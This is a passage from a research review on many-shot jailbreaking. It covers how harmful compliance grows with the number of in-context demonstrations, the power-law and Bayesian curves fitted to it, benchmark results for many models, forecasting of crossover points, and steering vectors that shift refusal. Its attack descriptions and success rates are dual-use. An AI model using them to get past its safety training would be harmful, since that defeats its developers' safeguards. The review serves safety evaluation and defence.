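The two findings are largely compatible, because a model can resemble a Bayesian observer without meeting the exact conditions. Forgetting already violates the condition that the order of independent flips should not matter. With γ = 0.9, three heads followed by three tails give heads a probability of 44%, while the reverse order gives 56%. But forgetting doesn't explain the drift, because if a model draws each new flip from its own discounted prediction, its next prediction is the same on average. The drift is therefore a departure from Bayesian updating beyond the one Gupta and colleagues fitted.

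Larger models don't necessarily come closer to the right answer. *BayesBench* (2026), which shares its name with the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, gave models 100 coin flips one at a time. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%.

### How much evidence stands behind an estimate

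Li and colleagues argue that comparing predictions in this way misses half of the question. *LLMs are Bayesian, in expectation, not in realization* (Chlon and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers they cite for making such comparisons, along with work by Falck and Gupta. After one head in two flips or twenty heads in forty, the predicted probability of heads is 50%, so the next prediction alone can't distinguish the two cases. One more head should raise the prediction to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second.

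To measure the difference, Li and colleagues gave models some initial evidence about a coin, added *m* new flips, and recorded how the final estimate depended on each. They define the evidence weight as

*w* = *m* · *a* / *S*,

where *a* is how strongly the final estimate follows the initial evidence and *S* is how strongly it follows the new flips. (This *a* is unrelated to the one in Kawada and Kellis's formula.) A Bayesian observer who starts with no preference, sees 64 flips and then sees 16 more has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 64. If a model's estimate instead depended equally on the old and new flips, its first 64 would be worth only 16.

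The initial evidence came either as a record, which listed every flip, or as a summary, which gave the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin. Nine open models weighed 64 flips as if there were 20 to 53 of them in a record and 9 to 151 in a summary, depending on the model. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered, although the two questions in the table below have the same Bayesian answer.

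| Model | Record, asked for expected heads in 100 flips | Summary, same question | Record, asked for chance of heads on next flip | Summary, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Even the layout of the flips changed their effect. When 16 new flips followed a record of 64 under a separate heading, the next-flip predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B responded about two to four times as strongly as a Bayesian observer's would. When the same flips continued the line, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions didn't respond, Qwen3-8B's barely responded, and Qwen3.8-27B's responded about as strongly as a Bayesian observer's would.

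Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of the evidence. Each answer depends on what the model extracts from the text when it answers, so the form of the text affects the weight of the evidence. The effect of reasoning supports this explanation. When Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67, in both the record and the summary. They used the written total even when they had miscounted. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

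### What carries over to refusal

The results support using a sum of log-odds to predict override, provided researchers fit the weights to each model. The weights usually move in the right direction as a cue becomes more or less informative, but they can be several times too large or too small. Models weigh evidence less dependably when the text only describes a source as unreliable, or when they could detect the problem by checking.

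A prior weight below 1 would make safety training easier to override. In the earlier example of a model that starts at odds of 1:1000, a single discount of the prior to 0.4 would move the crossover from ten demonstrations to four. The log-odds would rise by nearly five between zero demonstrations and one, then by 0.69 with each further demonstration. Researchers could look for this initial jump, but it may not appear, because post-training aims to make refusals hold up against the user's text, whereas no one trained the models specifically to defend their first guess at a sum.

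Forgetting earlier demonstrations could make safety training easier or harder to override, depending on whether the trained prior fades too. Suppose that each new demonstration adds 0.69 to the log-odds of compliance and reduces the effect of all earlier ones by 10%. The total evidence can never exceed 6.9, however long the prompt. If the prior fades at the same rate, a long enough run of harmful demonstrations will always override it. If the prior stays constant because it is stored in the model's weights, a model whose starting odds of complying are one in a million would never reach even odds.

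## How does harmful behaviour grow with the number of demonstrations?

In 2024, Anil and colleagues measured how harmful behaviour grows with the number of demonstrations, using prompts of up to about 70,000 tokens and three kinds of test. The first consisted of requests for help with harmful activities, such as deceiving people or obtaining illegal goods. The second used yes-or-no questions designed to detect traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third used 568 harmless questions, on topics such as Cantonese opera, with demonstrations of an assistant answering such questions with insults.

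Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, though those with psychopathy questions also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. All five models are old, so their rates are weak evidence of how current models behave. The share of harmful requests that Claude 2.0 answered rose gradually with the number of demonstrations, at a different pace for each topic.

| Demonstrations | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
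|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The number of demonstrations it takes for a model to respond harmfully more than 50% of the time can vary widely between behaviours. Claude 2.0 passed 50% at about eight demonstrations for insulting users and by 128 for deception and discrimination, but had not reached it by 205 for violence and hate. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer almost every time once the prompt held around 128 demonstrations.

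Later demonstrations also had less effect. The log-odds of a harmful reply about deception rose by 1.3 between 16 and 32 demonstrations, by 0.9 between 32 and 64, and by 0.6 between 64 and 128. Each step adds twice as many demonstrations as the last, so the average increase per demonstration fell from 0.08 to about 0.01. Some of this decline may come from averaging across questions, since the questions most likely to get a harmful reply get one after fewer demonstrations, leaving those that need more.

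A separate group within the same team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best other attack HarmBench's developers had tried on it. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, also found the effect in Italian. Across six small open models, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32. One of the six, Gemma 2B, seemed to become safer at 32 demonstrations, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had started to produce nonsense, which their classifier counted as safe.

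### The power law

When Anil and colleagues plotted the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers against the number of demonstrations, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points settled onto nearly straight lines once there were enough demonstrations. A straight line on such a plot is a power law, and the full formula is

average negative log-likelihood = *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *K*,

where *n* is the number of demonstrations.

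*C*, the intercept, sets the starting height of the curve, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls. *K* is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses, however long the prompt. The line stays straight if *K* is zero and gradually flattens if *K* is positive.

Suppose *C* is 10, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. The negative log-likelihood is then 10 with one demonstration, 5 with four and 1 with 100. Each quadrupling of the number of demonstrations halves it. If the harmful answer is a single word such as "yes", and the negative log-likelihood is the same for every question, the probability of that answer is e raised to minus the negative log-likelihood. The table below gives the results, with an *α* of 1 for comparison.

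| Demonstrations | Negative log-likelihood, *α* = 0.5 | Probability, *α* = 0.5 | Negative log-likelihood, *α* = 1 | Probability, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.63 | 54% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.10 | 90% |
| 256 | 0.63 | 54% | 0.04 | 96% |

With the lower exponent, the negative log-likelihood falls along the same straight line on log-log axes throughout, so the model has no breaking point. A tester who tried only 4 and 256 demonstrations might infer one, because the rate would rise from below 1% to above 50%. The probability rises fastest per doubling when the negative log-likelihood passes 1, at a probability of 37%. A higher exponent makes the rise earlier and steeper. In this example, the probability passes 50% at about 208 demonstrations with an exponent of 0.5 and at about 14 with an exponent of 1.

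A floor in the negative log-likelihood limits how probable the harmful answer can become. If *K* were 0.69, that probability could never exceed 50%, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contained. On the psychopathy questions, the rates came close to 100%, so any floor there must be very low.

The formula has no finite value at zero demonstrations, a case that matters a lot to safety testers. Anil and colleagues also fitted a version that replaces *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*꜀, where *n*꜀ is another fitted number. This version is finite at zero and described the psychopathy results well even with few demonstrations. The researchers acknowledge that an extra fitted number nearly always improves a fit.

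Converting the negative log-likelihood curve into a compliance rate works only for short answers, since a model can word a long answer in many ways. The conversion also underestimates the rate when the probability of a harmful answer varies between questions. If a model gives the harmful answer with 90% probability on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half, its average rate is 45%, but its average negative log-likelihood is 3.5, which converts to a rate of only 3%.

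### What the power law implies for adding evidence

For a yes-or-no answer that has become likely, the negative log-likelihood is almost exactly one divided by the odds. If the negative log-likelihood follows a power law with no floor, the odds therefore grow in proportion to *n*^*α*, and the log-odds grow linearly with the logarithm of *n*. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations adds 0.69 × *α* to the log-odds. If each demonstration instead added a fixed amount to the log-odds, the negative log-likelihood would fall exponentially, far faster than a power law.

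This conclusion comes from the formula, but some later measurements agree with it. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports attack success rates for Qwen3-VL-8B when harmful text demonstrations were spread over the turns of a conversation. The rate was 23.7% with one demonstration, 28.8% with two, 38.2% with four and 47.1% with eight. The three doublings raised the log-odds of success by 0.26, 0.42 and 0.37. If each demonstration had added the same amount to the log-odds, every doubling would have added twice as much as the one before.

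The simplest formula in the same paper gives every demonstration equal weight, and the paper's main results don't fit it either. For GPT-5.4, the first four text demonstrations raised the log-odds by 1.2 and the next eight by 0.8. For Gemini 3.5, the figures were 0.9 and 0.5. The success rate rises with every added batch, as the theory predicts, but later demonstrations add less than equal weighting implies.

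Logarithmic growth is even slower than the square-root growth considered earlier. If a model has odds of 1:1000 after one demonstration and the exponent is 1, it needs about 1,000 demonstrations to reach even odds. But unless there is a floor, the total still has no upper limit, so the crossover would always come eventually.

### Harmless tasks and larger models

The power law also appears where no refusal is involved, so safety training can't be its source. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six ordinary question sets covering logic, trivia, common sense and similar subjects. The negative log-likelihood of the target answers again followed power laws. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, a developer could find it hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging in-context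 learning. The argument isn't conclusive, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

Larger models often learn faster from demonstrations, and this held for harmful demonstrations too. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have higher exponents and to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues warned that many-shot prompts might therefore work better on larger models.

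However, their appendix covers an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, and there the exponent did not depend on model size for TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Larger models were better at these tasks by a fixed amount at every number of demonstrations. The psychopathy questions did not follow this pattern, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task.

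Newer results do not show that larger models are easier to override. In the *Posterior Reweighting* experiments, the attack success rate for the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 37% without demonstrations to 72% with twelve text demonstrations. For the largest, with 30 billion, it rose from 21% to 60%. The larger model was safer both with and without demonstrations, although its log-odds rose slightly more (1.8 against 1.5). A model can therefore learn more from each demonstration and still be harder to override, if its initial odds of harmful behaviour are low enough.

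### Why a power law?

Anil and colleagues propose an explanation based on induction heads, which are attention circuits that find an earlier pattern in the text and copy what followed it. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. Their simplified model of in-context learning has three steps:

1. Early layers of the network compress each demonstration into a summary at its last token.
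2. An attention head averages the summaries and passes the result to the final question.
3. The remaining layers use this average to produce the answer.

Individual summaries vary, but the random error in their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of demonstrations, *n*, grows. Positive and negative errors cancel in their first-order effect on the answer, and the remaining effect shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1. A second process gives the same exponent. Attention heads usually place some of their attention on a marker at the start of the text, and adding demonstrations reduces the marker's share roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

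This explanation remains a sketch, and its creators left testing it in real networks to others. It also predicts a fixed exponent, while the exponents they measured varied with model size. It averages demonstrations, so the success rate approaches a limit as more are added, whereas the cue model sums evidence, which can grow for as long as the prompt does. The two accounts' predictions would be hard to tell apart at 50 demonstrations but might differ greatly at 5,000.

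*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tracks how a model's activations change as the number of demonstrations increases from one to 16 and the final harmful question stays the same. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations at the end of the prompt moved step by step from a region typical of harmful requests to one typical of harmless requests. The paper interprets this drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which each demonstration acts like one training step on a harmful example.

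The measured drift is consistent with evidence accumulating gradually, but the paper's equation explains it less well than the text suggests. The equation divides the total effect by the number of demonstrations, so 16 similar demonstrations would move the activations no further than one would. Something the equation leaves out must make the drift grow.

### How newer models respond

Studies from 2026 have tested many-shot prompts on newer models, but their rates are not comparable with one another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks written in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged them against detailed instructions.

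Many-shot prompts can also mislead judges. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a confused model may repeat the hundreds of harmful answers in the prompt. A judge that looks for harmful content, such as LlamaGuard-3, can count this repetition as a successful attack. The paper instead uses StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and useful harmful answer. It tests three models on 400 HarmBench requests and keeps the highest score from three attempts at each.

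| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Llama's score climbs until about 64 demonstrations and then levels off well below the maximum, while the two Qwen models' scores are still rising slowly at 256. Llama's plateau could mean that the curve has reached a floor in the power law, or that the model's answers became less useful in very long prompts, since StrongREJECT measures quality as well as willingness.

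*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks* used LlamaGuard-3 as its judge and found a similar plateau for Llama-3.1-8B, where the attack success rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. The paper elsewhere lists 63.5% as the result for 32 demonstrations, so the position of the peak is uncertain. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256. Two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, also became less safe as the prompt grew, but their rates reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Claude 2.0 consistently gave harmful replies at that length, although it was tested on different questions and with a different judge.

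One recent model barely responds to demonstrations. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with between 4 and 128 demonstrations in the prompt. Harmful demonstrations made Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B more compliant. The compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed low and nearly flat. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to withstand many-shot prompts. Gemma-4-31B came out in 2026, so harmful demonstrations still work on some recent models.

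The flat curve shows that an open model can resist many-shot prompts without an external filter. But 128 demonstrations is not a long prompt by current standards, and the results can't rule out a rise with more demonstrations.

The newest proprietary models with a published curve in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, which *Posterior Reweighting* tested with up to twelve demonstrations.

| Text demonstrations | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 |
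|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with Claude 2.0's much lower rates at a similar number of demonstrations, because the researchers had altered the demonstrations to make the attack stronger, and the requests succeeded fairly often even without demonstrations. The results show that demonstrations still shift these models' behaviour, but not how the models would respond to a plain many-shot prompt with hundreds of examples.

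None of these newer studies tested a Claude model, so they can't show how far Anthropic has flattened the curve since Claude 2.0. Outside researchers may be unable to measure the model's own curve in commercial products with separate filters, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

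## Can the rest of the curve be forecast from its first few points?

Testing a model on very long prompts is expensive, so a developer may want to forecast how it will respond at lengths nobody has tried. Anil and colleagues argued that power laws make this possible, because a researcher can fit a curve to results from short prompts and extend it to longer ones. *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a different curve. In one controlled test, that curve gave better forecasts than the power law, but only when very little of the data was available.

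### Deriving the Bayesian curve

The derivation starts from a set of tasks that a prompt might call for, such as behaving like a safe assistant or like one that answers anything. Task *m* has probability ρₘ before any demonstrations, and an answer of the demonstrated kind has probability *P*ₘ under that task. Demonstrations change the probabilities of the tasks but not the values of *P*ₘ.

Each demonstration multiplies the probability of task *m* by *P*ₘ, and Bayes' rule then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After *n* demonstrations, the probability of task *m* is therefore proportional to ρₘ*P*ₘ^*n*. The probability that the next answer will also be of the demonstrated kind is the average of the *P*ₘ, weighted by these updated task probabilities:

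*p*(*n*) = Σₘ ρₘ*P*ₘ^(*n*+1) / Σₘ ρₘ*P*ₘ^*n*.

A demonstration can be one word or several paragraphs long, so Arora and colleagues replace *n* with *Kn*, where the efficiency coefficient *K* sets how much evidence one demonstration provides. (Anil and colleagues use the same letter for the floor of their power law, which is *F* from here on.)

The formula still has more unknowns than the data can settle. As a curve levels off, it reveals how probable the demonstrated answers are under the demonstrated task, but it never directly reveals how probable they would be under each of the others. The version that forecast best assumes that all the other tasks give these answers the same probability. It needs only *P*₊ for the demonstrated task, *P*₋ for everything else, and two priors, ρ₊ and ρ₋, that add up to 1:

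*p*(*n*) = (ρ₊*P*₊^(*Kn*+1) + ρ₋*P*₋^(*Kn*+1)) / (ρ₊*P*₊^(*Kn*) + ρ₋*P*₋^(*Kn*)).

Dividing the first term of the denominator by the second gives the odds of the demonstrated task, and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of the demonstrated task = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + *n* · *K* · log(*P*₊/*P*₋).

Like the cue model, Arora and colleagues' model starts with a prior and adds a fixed amount of evidence from each demonstration, though they don't describe this as cue integration. As the log-odds rise, the probability of the demonstrated answer moves from about *P*₋ to about *P*₊.

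Suppose the prior odds of the harmful task are 1:1000, *P*₊ is 0.8, *P*₋ is 0.05 and *K* is 0.25. The ratio of *P*₊ to *P*₋ is 16, and 16^0.25 is 2, so each demonstration doubles the odds.

| Demonstrations | Odds of the harmful task | Probability of the harmful task | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 32:1000 | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 1024:1000 | 50.6% | 42.9% |
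| 20 | 1049:1 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

Doubling *K* to 0.5 would halve the number of demonstrations needed to reach each row.

The example also shows why forecasting is hard. If the prior odds are changed to 2.14:1000, *P*₊ to 0.4 and *K* to one-third, each demonstration still doubles the odds. The new curve stays within 0.1 percentage points of the old one up to five demonstrations, but it gives 29% instead of 43% at ten and 40% instead of 80% at twenty. The early points show how quickly harmful answers are becoming more likely, but they are almost no help in predicting where the curve will level off. A tester using five-demonstration prompts would need to sample several hundred thousand replies to tell the two curves apart.

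### Rival curves

Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three others: the power law and the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues had fitted, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of *n*. They chose the logistic curve because it also levels off at both ends.

| Curve | Negative log-likelihood | At zero demonstrations | With very many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *C* · *n*^(−*α*) + *F* | infinite | *F* |
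| Bounded power | *C* · (1 + *n*/*n*꜀)^(−*α*) + *F* | *C* + *F* | *F* |
| Logistic | *C* / (1 + (*n*/*n*꜀)^*α*) + *F* | *C* + *F* | *F* |
| Bayesian | −log *p*(*n*) | −log(ρ₊*P*₊ + ρ₋*P*₋) | −log *P*₊ |

The choice of curve can affect a forecast more than the data do. In the first example above, the probability of a harmful answer is 5.1% with one demonstration and 7.3% with five. A power law with no floor, fitted to those two points, forecasts 10% at twenty demonstrations, while the Bayesian formula forecasts 80%. The Bayesian formula is correct in this example only because it generated the numbers. If a real model followed a power law, the Bayesian forecast could be just as far off.

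In the Bayesian formula, every demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds of the harmful task, but in most of the measurements on real models, later demonstrations added less.

Bigelow and colleagues build the slowdown into their model as an assumption. An ideal Bayesian learner in their yes-or-no tasks would gain the same evidence from every demonstration, so its total evidence would be proportional to *N*. They assume instead that the negative log-likelihood of each successive demonstration falls as a power law with exponent *α*. Adding up those values gives total evidence proportional to *N*^(1−*α*), which is the square-root rule from earlier when *α* is 0.5. The researchers add this discount to match earlier measurements and fit its size to the data; Bayes' rule doesn't imply it. The resulting model isn't fully consistent with the power law that motivated it, because once the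 harmful answer is likely, the model's negative log-likelihood falls faster than any power of *N*.

### A test on artificial text

To test forecasts under controlled conditions, Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text drawn in equal shares from five random processes. Each test prompt contained many short sequences from one process, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each sequence. The models had up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. Those with one or two layers did not learn from the prompt, so the researchers excluded them from the averages.

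The researchers fitted each formula to the beginning of a curve and measured its error on the rest. They divided the root-mean-square error by the average true probability, so a value of 0.05 means the forecast typically missed by 5% of that average. The table gives averages over five model sizes.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Logistic | Bounded power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
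| First 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.114 |
| First 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| First 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| First 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

When fitted to the first 5% of the curve, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error at all five model sizes. With 10%, it had the lowest error only for the two smallest models, and with half the curve, all four formulas did equally well. In a summary table in the same paper, the Bayesian formula still leads at 10%, with an error of 0.047 compared with 0.066 for the power law, but the table apparently covers a different set of trained models.

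The Bayesian formula may forecast well from so few points because it allows fewer shapes than its rivals. The version that left all the unknown probabilities free supports this explanation. It had almost the lowest error of any formula when fitted to whole curves (0.027), but by far the highest when forecasting from the first 5% (0.182). A researcher who chose the formula that best fitted the available points could easily have picked the worst forecaster.

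The setting also favoured the Bayesian formula because the training text came from a handful of separate tasks, as the derivation assumes, and each prompt used only one of them. The fitted values made sense in this setting: the priors were roughly equal, matching the tasks' equal shares of the training text, and *K* was generally higher for deeper models and for longer examples. No one knows what the tasks are for a commercial chatbot, or even whether its behaviour divides into separate tasks.

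### Real models

Arora and colleagues then studied seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used six sets of questions, covering factual claims, logic, three harmful personality traits, and harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and question set, they created 50 prompts, each of which filled the context window with demonstrations.

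Here they fitted the formulas to whole curves and did not test forecasts. The average errors were 0.160 for the logistic curve, 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and in the one significant result they mention for the Bayesian formula, the logistic curve fitted better.

These averages combine very different results for different types of question. On the yes-or-no personality questions, the Bayesian formula's error averaged about 0.05. On HarmBench, all four formulas had average errors between 0.62 and 0.66, and for Gemma 2B the typical error was larger than the average probability. Some of the high HarmBench error may be due to the measure, since dividing by a very low average probability inflates the error. The researchers also measured only the probability of the opening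 words "Here is how" on HarmBench, rather than judging whole replies.

The formulas therefore fitted worst on the requests that matter most for safety. The paper's results for real models don't fully support the claim in its abstract that the Bayesian laws accurately predict when suppressed behaviour will return.

The researchers consider their results compatible with Bayesian learning but don't claim to have proved it, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. An average curve also can't show the inconsistencies that Falck and colleagues found between a model's successive predictions.

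Bigelow and colleagues come closer to forecasting an override in real models. Their formula predicted crossover points with a correlation of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But they tested it on held-out steering strengths, not on longer prompts. They had already fitted it to prompts with up to 128 demonstrations, so the correlations don't show that one can forecast the effect of long prompts from short ones.

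### Making a forecast and checking it

Log-probabilities are worth measuring on short prompts because they can show a change even on the flat part of the curve and take little compute to collect. A language model processes text from left to right, so a single pass over a prompt with 100 demonstrations gives the probability of the first answer with no earlier demonstrations, of the second answer after one demonstration, and so on. Anil and colleagues measured their curves this way. They also put largely the same questions at every position, since otherwise a run of easy questions could look like an effect of prompt length.

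Researchers should fit several curves to the first few points. If the Bayesian, logistic and two power-law formulas all put the crossover near 200 demonstrations, the forecast doesn't depend much on which formula is right. If their estimates range from 50 to 5,000, the early data aren't enough to locate the crossover, and researchers should report the whole range.

A researcher could fit the curves to prompts with up to 16 demonstrations, check the forecasts at 32, 64 and 128, and only then extend them to 1,000. They should choose the formulas and error measure before looking at the results for the longer prompts.

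In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on ordinary tasks, giving versions of Llama 2 up to 511 demonstrations of arithmetic, common-sense questions or translation. Their formula multiplies three terms: one that rises and levels off with training compute, one that does the same with prompt length, and a penalty for prompts longer than the model can handle. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation, and they report that it also worked for longer prompts left out of the fit. This is encouraging, but nothing in these tasks corresponds to a trained refusal. *Context Scaling* (2026), a survey of the field, calls their formula a restricted scaling law and finds that the closest counterparts to the well-known laws for training are curves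 that each apply to a single mechanism.

A forecast of the crossover point needs error bars, because small errors in the fitted exponent cause large errors in the forecast. In the earlier power-law example, with *C* at 10, *α* at 0.5 and no floor, the harmful answer reached 50% at about 208 demonstrations. An exponent of 0.55 would move that to 128, and one of 0.45 to 377. With the exponent still at 0.5, adding a floor of 0.35, which caps the probability at 70%, would move it to about 850.

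Measurements from the same prompt are not independent, so treating each point as a separate experiment makes the error bars too narrow. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) tests whether its curves have any slope with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups of related measurements at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the slope varies. For a jailbreak curve, each group could be one prompt with all of its demonstrations, and the same procedure would give a range for the crossover point. The paper also expresses the slope as the percentage change in error for each doubling of the number of examples, such as −5.9%, which is easier to interpret than an exponent.

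A small set of test questions can distort the curve. Earlier researchers had reported that when an attack repeats a request many times with small variations, success follows a power law in the number of attempts and then switches to exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the power law wasn't clean and that the limited size of the datasets could explain the apparent switch. A bend at the far end of a demonstration curve could have the same cause, which can be tested by using a larger set of questions.

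**Forecasts should allow for degradation near the end of the context window.** Many of the models that Arora and colleagues tested did worse there, so the researchers used only the first 90% of the window. Montgomery and colleagues measured this degradation with a test in which models find information in long texts. A version of Llama-2-7B with a 128k-token limit scored 0.78 on prompts of 4k tokens, 0.38 at 64k, and 0.13 when the prompt filled the window. A version with a 64k limit scored only 0.23 at 64k, so both prompt length and closeness to the limit seem to matter.

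A curve can turn down for other reasons too. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini became less accurate at predicting from tables of data as the number of examples rose from 64 to 512. The ranking of models can also change as demonstrations are added. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B was far ahead of other models with four demonstrations on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but came last with 128. As Arora and colleagues fitted them, none of the four formulas above can reproduce a decline in the demonstrated behaviour.

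In a jailbreak test, a researcher can check a drop in harmful answers by running a harmless task at the same prompt length. If the model also does worse on that task, the drop in harmful answers is poor evidence of safety.

**Each model and way of answering needs its own measurement.** Montgomery and colleagues fitted their formula to two sizes of Llama 2 and then applied it to five other models. Most errors were below 0.07, but the formula underestimated Gemma-2-2B by 0.26 on common-sense questions.

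Letting a model reason before it answers could also change the curve. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to update their beliefs about invented proteins as experimental results came in, and compared their stated probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, while modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer and stayed consistent over more than ten results. A forecast based on immediate answers may therefore not hold for the same model when it reasons first, although stating a probability is a different task from deciding whether to refuse.

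## How do steering vectors trade off against demonstrations?

If steering and demonstrations both shift the log-odds, a given amount of steering should have the same effect as a certain number of demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula for this equivalence and tested it by varying both at once. A developer could use it to estimate how many more demonstrations an override would take with a protective vector, or how many fewer it would take when a vector added for another purpose weakens refusals.

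### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector by taking a difference of means. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives the example of making a model handle code more safely. The researcher runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for the malicious prompts from the average for the safe ones.

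Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If activations average (3, 1) on the safe prompts and (1, 2) on the malicious ones, the vector *d* is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it with a strength of *m* = 0.5 turns activations of (0, 4) into (1, 3.5), and *m* = −0.5 turns them into (−1, 4.5). Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels their random differences and keeps whatever consistently separates the two sets.

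To build a steering vector for a personality trait, Bigelow and colleagues contrasted questions followed by the answer that fits the trait with questions followed by the other answer. Steering worked best at one layer in each model, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, and had no clear effect at most other layers.

A vector's power also depends on the examples used to make it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) used the same method to make refusal vectors for Llama-3.1-8B from seven datasets. They scored each vector by how often it turned refusals into compliance and compliance into refusals, and the scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 out of 1. The same steering strength can therefore have different effects with different vectors, so researchers have to measure how much each vector shifts the log-odds.

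### Combining steering and demonstrations

Bigelow and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If so, the log-odds of a behaviour are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

log-odds = *w*·*v* + constant.

Here *v* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, and *w*·*v* means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Steering replaces *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*, which changes the sum to

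*w*·*v* + *m*(*w*·*d*) + constant.

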